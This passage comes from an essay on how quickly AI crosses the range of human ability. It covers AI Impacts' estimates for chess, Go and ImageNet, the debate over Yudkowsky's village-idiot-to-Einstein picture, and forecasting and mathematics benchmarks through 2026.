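Reinforcement learning offers a way around the limit. The system tries things and learns from whether they worked, so it doesn't need a human example of the right answer. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Developers now use the same approach to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success depends on human taste or a ten-year medical trial. I therefore expect the limits of human-made text to slow AI at some tasks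 and hardly at all at others, making its ability more uneven.

AI research is somewhere in between. A computer can measure whether a new training method works, but each test takes computing power, and somebody has to choose which ideas are worth testing. Muehlhauser wrote in 2015 that almost nobody was working directly on recursive self-improvement because it was too far beyond what AI could do. Leading AI companies have since made automating their own research an explicit goal. This weakens Cegłowski's objection, because an AI can write the code and set the practice problems for its successor, much as human researchers do, without having to modify its own network. If engineers give it the job, it also doesn't need any ambition to improve itself, which Cegłowski doubted it would have.

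A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten (2023) cites researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of how quickly AI might take over human work, including AI research. He predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The share of jobs AI can do is a different measure from the distance between village idiot and Einstein, but even this forecast of very fast progress gives people about three years to watch AI approach human level across all jobs.

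## How fast has AI crossed the range of human ability?

AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in most of the games for which researchers have worked out the dates. It has crossed the human range much faster in recent cases, but still over months or years rather than the two and a half hours in Urban's story.

### Games and pictures

In 2020 Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa and colleagues at AI Impacts estimated how long AI took to cross the range of human ability at several tasks. For each task, they chose one human performance as the bottom of the range and another as the top, then looked up when a machine first reached each. All of these machines were Narrow AI.

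| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating (1957) | Above the best human rating (2006) | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner (about 1956) | Level with the world champion (1994) | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Better than the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner (1998) | High professional (2018) | About 21 |
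| Image recognition | Median of five volunteers (2012) | Better of two trained people (2015) | 3 |

Chess has the best measurements because players have Elo ratings based on their results. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800 and the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. A program may have played at about 800 in 1957, though the evidence for that is thin. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating. If the 1957 date is right, the crossing took about 49 years. It would be forty years if it ended when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

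An average chess player has a rating of about 1500, a third of the way from beginner to Carlsen. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that at many mental tasks the median practitioner is likewise much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. A machine that has just overtaken the average person may therefore still have most of the range to cross. Chess programs reached expert tournament level in 1978, after about 21 years, and needed another 28 years to surpass every human player.

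The top of the range is harder to pin down in the other games. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook became champion in 1994 without ever beating Marion Tinsley, who had cancer and withdrew after six draws. Grace (2020) puts the date for Go at 2017 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May, and by October a new version could win 89 of 100 games against the May version. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), the measure is whether machines could beat people at that video game. The first machine players came with the game and could see information that a human player can't.

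In all four games, AI took longer to get from beginner to champion than from its first attempt to beginner. Chess programs seem to have played like human beginners as soon as they could play a complete game. Bostrom describes the reverse, with nearly all the work coming before AI reaches the level of the village idiot. The comparison is a little unfair to him, though, because the count starts with the first working program. Even a bad chess program does something no chimpanzee can do, so these figures leave out the long stretch from mouse to village idiot.

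Image recognition looks more like Urban's drawing. Machines took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to reach that of a trained one. The test in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five people tried it, and the median volunteer got 19% wrong. A neural network called AlexNet got 15.3% wrong in 2012, and by 2015 another network got only 4.5% wrong, compared with 5.1% for the better of two people who had studied the categories. But nobody trains from childhood to label pictures, as people do for chess. If someone had, machines might have taken longer to cross the human range.

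AI Impacts concluded that AI takes on the order of decades to cross the range of human ability. It cautioned that most of the examples were board games and that general intelligence might behave differently.

### GPT-2, GPT-4 and the missing Einstein

Language models let people test the picture on something closer to general ability. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) could write a plausible paragraph and not much else, while GPT-4 (2023) could pass many professional exams. In 2023, a LessWrong user noted that if GPT-2 was roughly as intelligent as a chimp and GPT-4 was above the village idiot, AI seemed to have covered the long stretch of Yudkowsky's line in four years. The tiny stretch that remained should then take about a year at most, which implied Einstein-level AI by 2024, but it did not arrive by then.

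One participant replied that GPT-4 had not reached the village idiot, because it was much worse than any villager at most of what a villager uses a brain for, such as making long-term plans and physically carrying them out in a cluttered world. Another thought this was like judging a dolphin by how well it climbs trees, and that few people who talked to both GPT-4 and a villager would call the villager smarter.

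A more useful reply came from the history of chess. A program's results depend mostly on its strengths while it is far below human level, but on its weaknesses near the top, where strong opponents expose them. Chess programs were better than people at spotting short tactics long before they could beat champions, who were better at strategy. AI's progress relative to people might therefore slow in the human range, even if the village idiot and Einstein are close together.

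Others expected a slowdown because models learn by imitation, and the internet holds far less text by geniuses than by ordinary people. That prediction fits the first year or two after GPT-4 better than what followed. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It kept growing steadily after GPT-4, if anything faster than before.

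In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was staying near human level for longer than he had pictured. He had found it easier to imagine a machine with all the abilities than one with only some of them. In 2025 he accepted that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein. A defender suggested that his essay had only been about how much room there is above humans, but Yudkowsky rejected this defense and said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to cross the human range.

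He did add in his own favour that the stretch had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably not reached the village idiot until OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1 in 2024. He had also won a bet that AI would soon do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

Five years is short next to seventy-five, but AI has so far gone through the human range more slowly than the jump Yudkowsky predicted in 2008. He expected AI at some point to shoot far past everything else in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". That could still happen, since he was describing an AI that improves itself.

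### Forecasting, puzzles and mathematics in 2026

Forecasting is one of the best-documented recent cases. The forecasting site Metaculus has a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots predict the same real events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the gap for each season. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, and by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.03 in the next three quarters. When Metaculus next ran the comparison, in early 2026, the gap was 1.25 points. By summer it was 0.26, far too small to distinguish from luck.

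Judging by these scores, the bots seemed to be making no progress up to mid-2025, or even getting worse. They then closed nearly all of the gap by the next comparison. Crossing the full human range took longer, because the bots of 2024 were already well above the bottom of it.

Four of the professionals still ranked above every bot in the summer of 2026, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. On a separate test, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that the best AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

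How good a forecasting bot looks depends heavily on which entrants it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that came 37th of 551 in Metaculus's Summer 2025 Cup, ahead of more than 90% of entrants. But only 51 entrants had answered over three quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 37th among them, which put it in the bottom third of that group.

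The choice of AI matters just as much. In the summer of 2026, the ten best bots were level with the professionals, at the top of the human range. Typical AI was still some way down that range, and Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. AI scores rose steeply over the following months, but most of that rise was below human level. The test measures whether AI can do something that people can do, and it has no harder level that would require genius.

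In mathematics, AI took about fifteen months to go from the level of the best teenagers to solving problems that people had tried and failed to solve. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for teenagers. On FrontierMath, a harder test with problems that would challenge professional mathematicians, the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That September, AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each, though validating the solution could take several years. By October, it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

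This gives a rough answer to the puzzle from 2023. If GPT-4 marks the bottom of the human range and the open problems that AI had solved by October 2026 mark the top, AI crossed the range in about three and a half years, compared with four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If we use Yudkowsky's later date for the village idiot, the crossing took a little over two years, and the stretch before it took more than five. The stretch from village idiot to Einstein therefore took between two fifths and nine tenths as long as the one before it, which is shorter, as Yudkowsky said, but much longer than he drew it.

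Even this estimate probably makes the drawing look more accurate than it is. Companies were spending far more on AI by 2026 than in 2019, which shortened the crossing, and mathematics is one of AI's best subjects.

### Why no single date marks arrival

At the end of 2025, AI could solve 40% of a set of problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians. Three months later, the leading models could do almost none of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which people could solve. It is unclear whether to call those models above or below human level.

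In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that the question has no good answer. They call AI's mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities "strange intelligence", and they expect it to last. To give AI an overall score, someone would have to list every kind of task and decide how much each one counts. Any such choice is arbitrary, and an equally reasonable one could give a very different result.

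Whether an AI has passed human level can depend on how much weight each task gets. Suppose an average person scores 100 at both mathematics and housework, and an AI scores 200 at mathematics and 40 at housework. If the two tasks count equally, the AI's overall score is 120 and it has already passed human level. If housework counts three times as much as mathematics, the same AI scores only 80. Improving at both tasks by 10% a year, it would then take more than two years to reach human level.

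The definitions people use differ in the same way. By 2024 language models were scoring above the human average on IQ tests, so by that standard AI had already reached human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the standard because a machine's IQ score is a poor guide to its other abilities. Google DeepMind defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and in 2025 it thought this could come within years. Whether today's AI meets that definition depends on which tasks count and whether "humans" means average people or experts.

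Bostrom was stricter in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote of machines with enough general intelligence to "substitute for humans across the board". AI can't do that yet. Todd reports that people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and that by October 2026 it had not had a large effect on employment. Slow adoption explains part of this, but if AI could already do everyone's job, we would expect a larger effect.

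Susan Schneider, another philosopher, describes a still narrower standard, on which an AI must behave just like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. A machine might never meet it, because its strong abilities would move further beyond a normal person's while its weak ones caught up. Schneider therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that AI must be human-level in this sense before it becomes superintelligent. In terms of Bostrom's train, AI could get past Humanville without ever being in the station.

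### Were the onlookers amused and then shocked?

Urban predicted that people would find AI cute when it reached the village idiot's level, and then be stunned by what came next. People did go through an amused stage, when language models were well known for failing to count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders mostly expected slightly too much. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he underestimated it too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and by September it had scored about three times that.

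Mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, over a thousand published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. If the September solution is right, that was about 28 years too late. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

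One of Todd's explanations for his errors is close to Urban's point about straight lines and curves. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had been treating it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, so the early gains looked negligible to him, as a thousandth of a brain does in Urban's account of computer hardware.

Todd's review leans towards benchmarks and company revenue, which have grown especially fast. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, as most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on growth or jobs by now. So far, many of the people who misjudged AI's progress still work much as before, although Urban wrote that "we won't know what hit us".

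AI has also surprised close observers, one field at a time. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks that this was probably true at the time and that AI is now close to the top humans. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in this, but the Metaculus scores support his view. Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) that even a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

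Those forecasters knew for a season or more that they were losing their lead. Urban's onlookers get no such warning, because his AI goes from dim to brilliant at everything at once. When a machine masters only one skill, people can also decide that the skill never required much intelligence, as many did with chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a remark attributed to the computer scientist John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."
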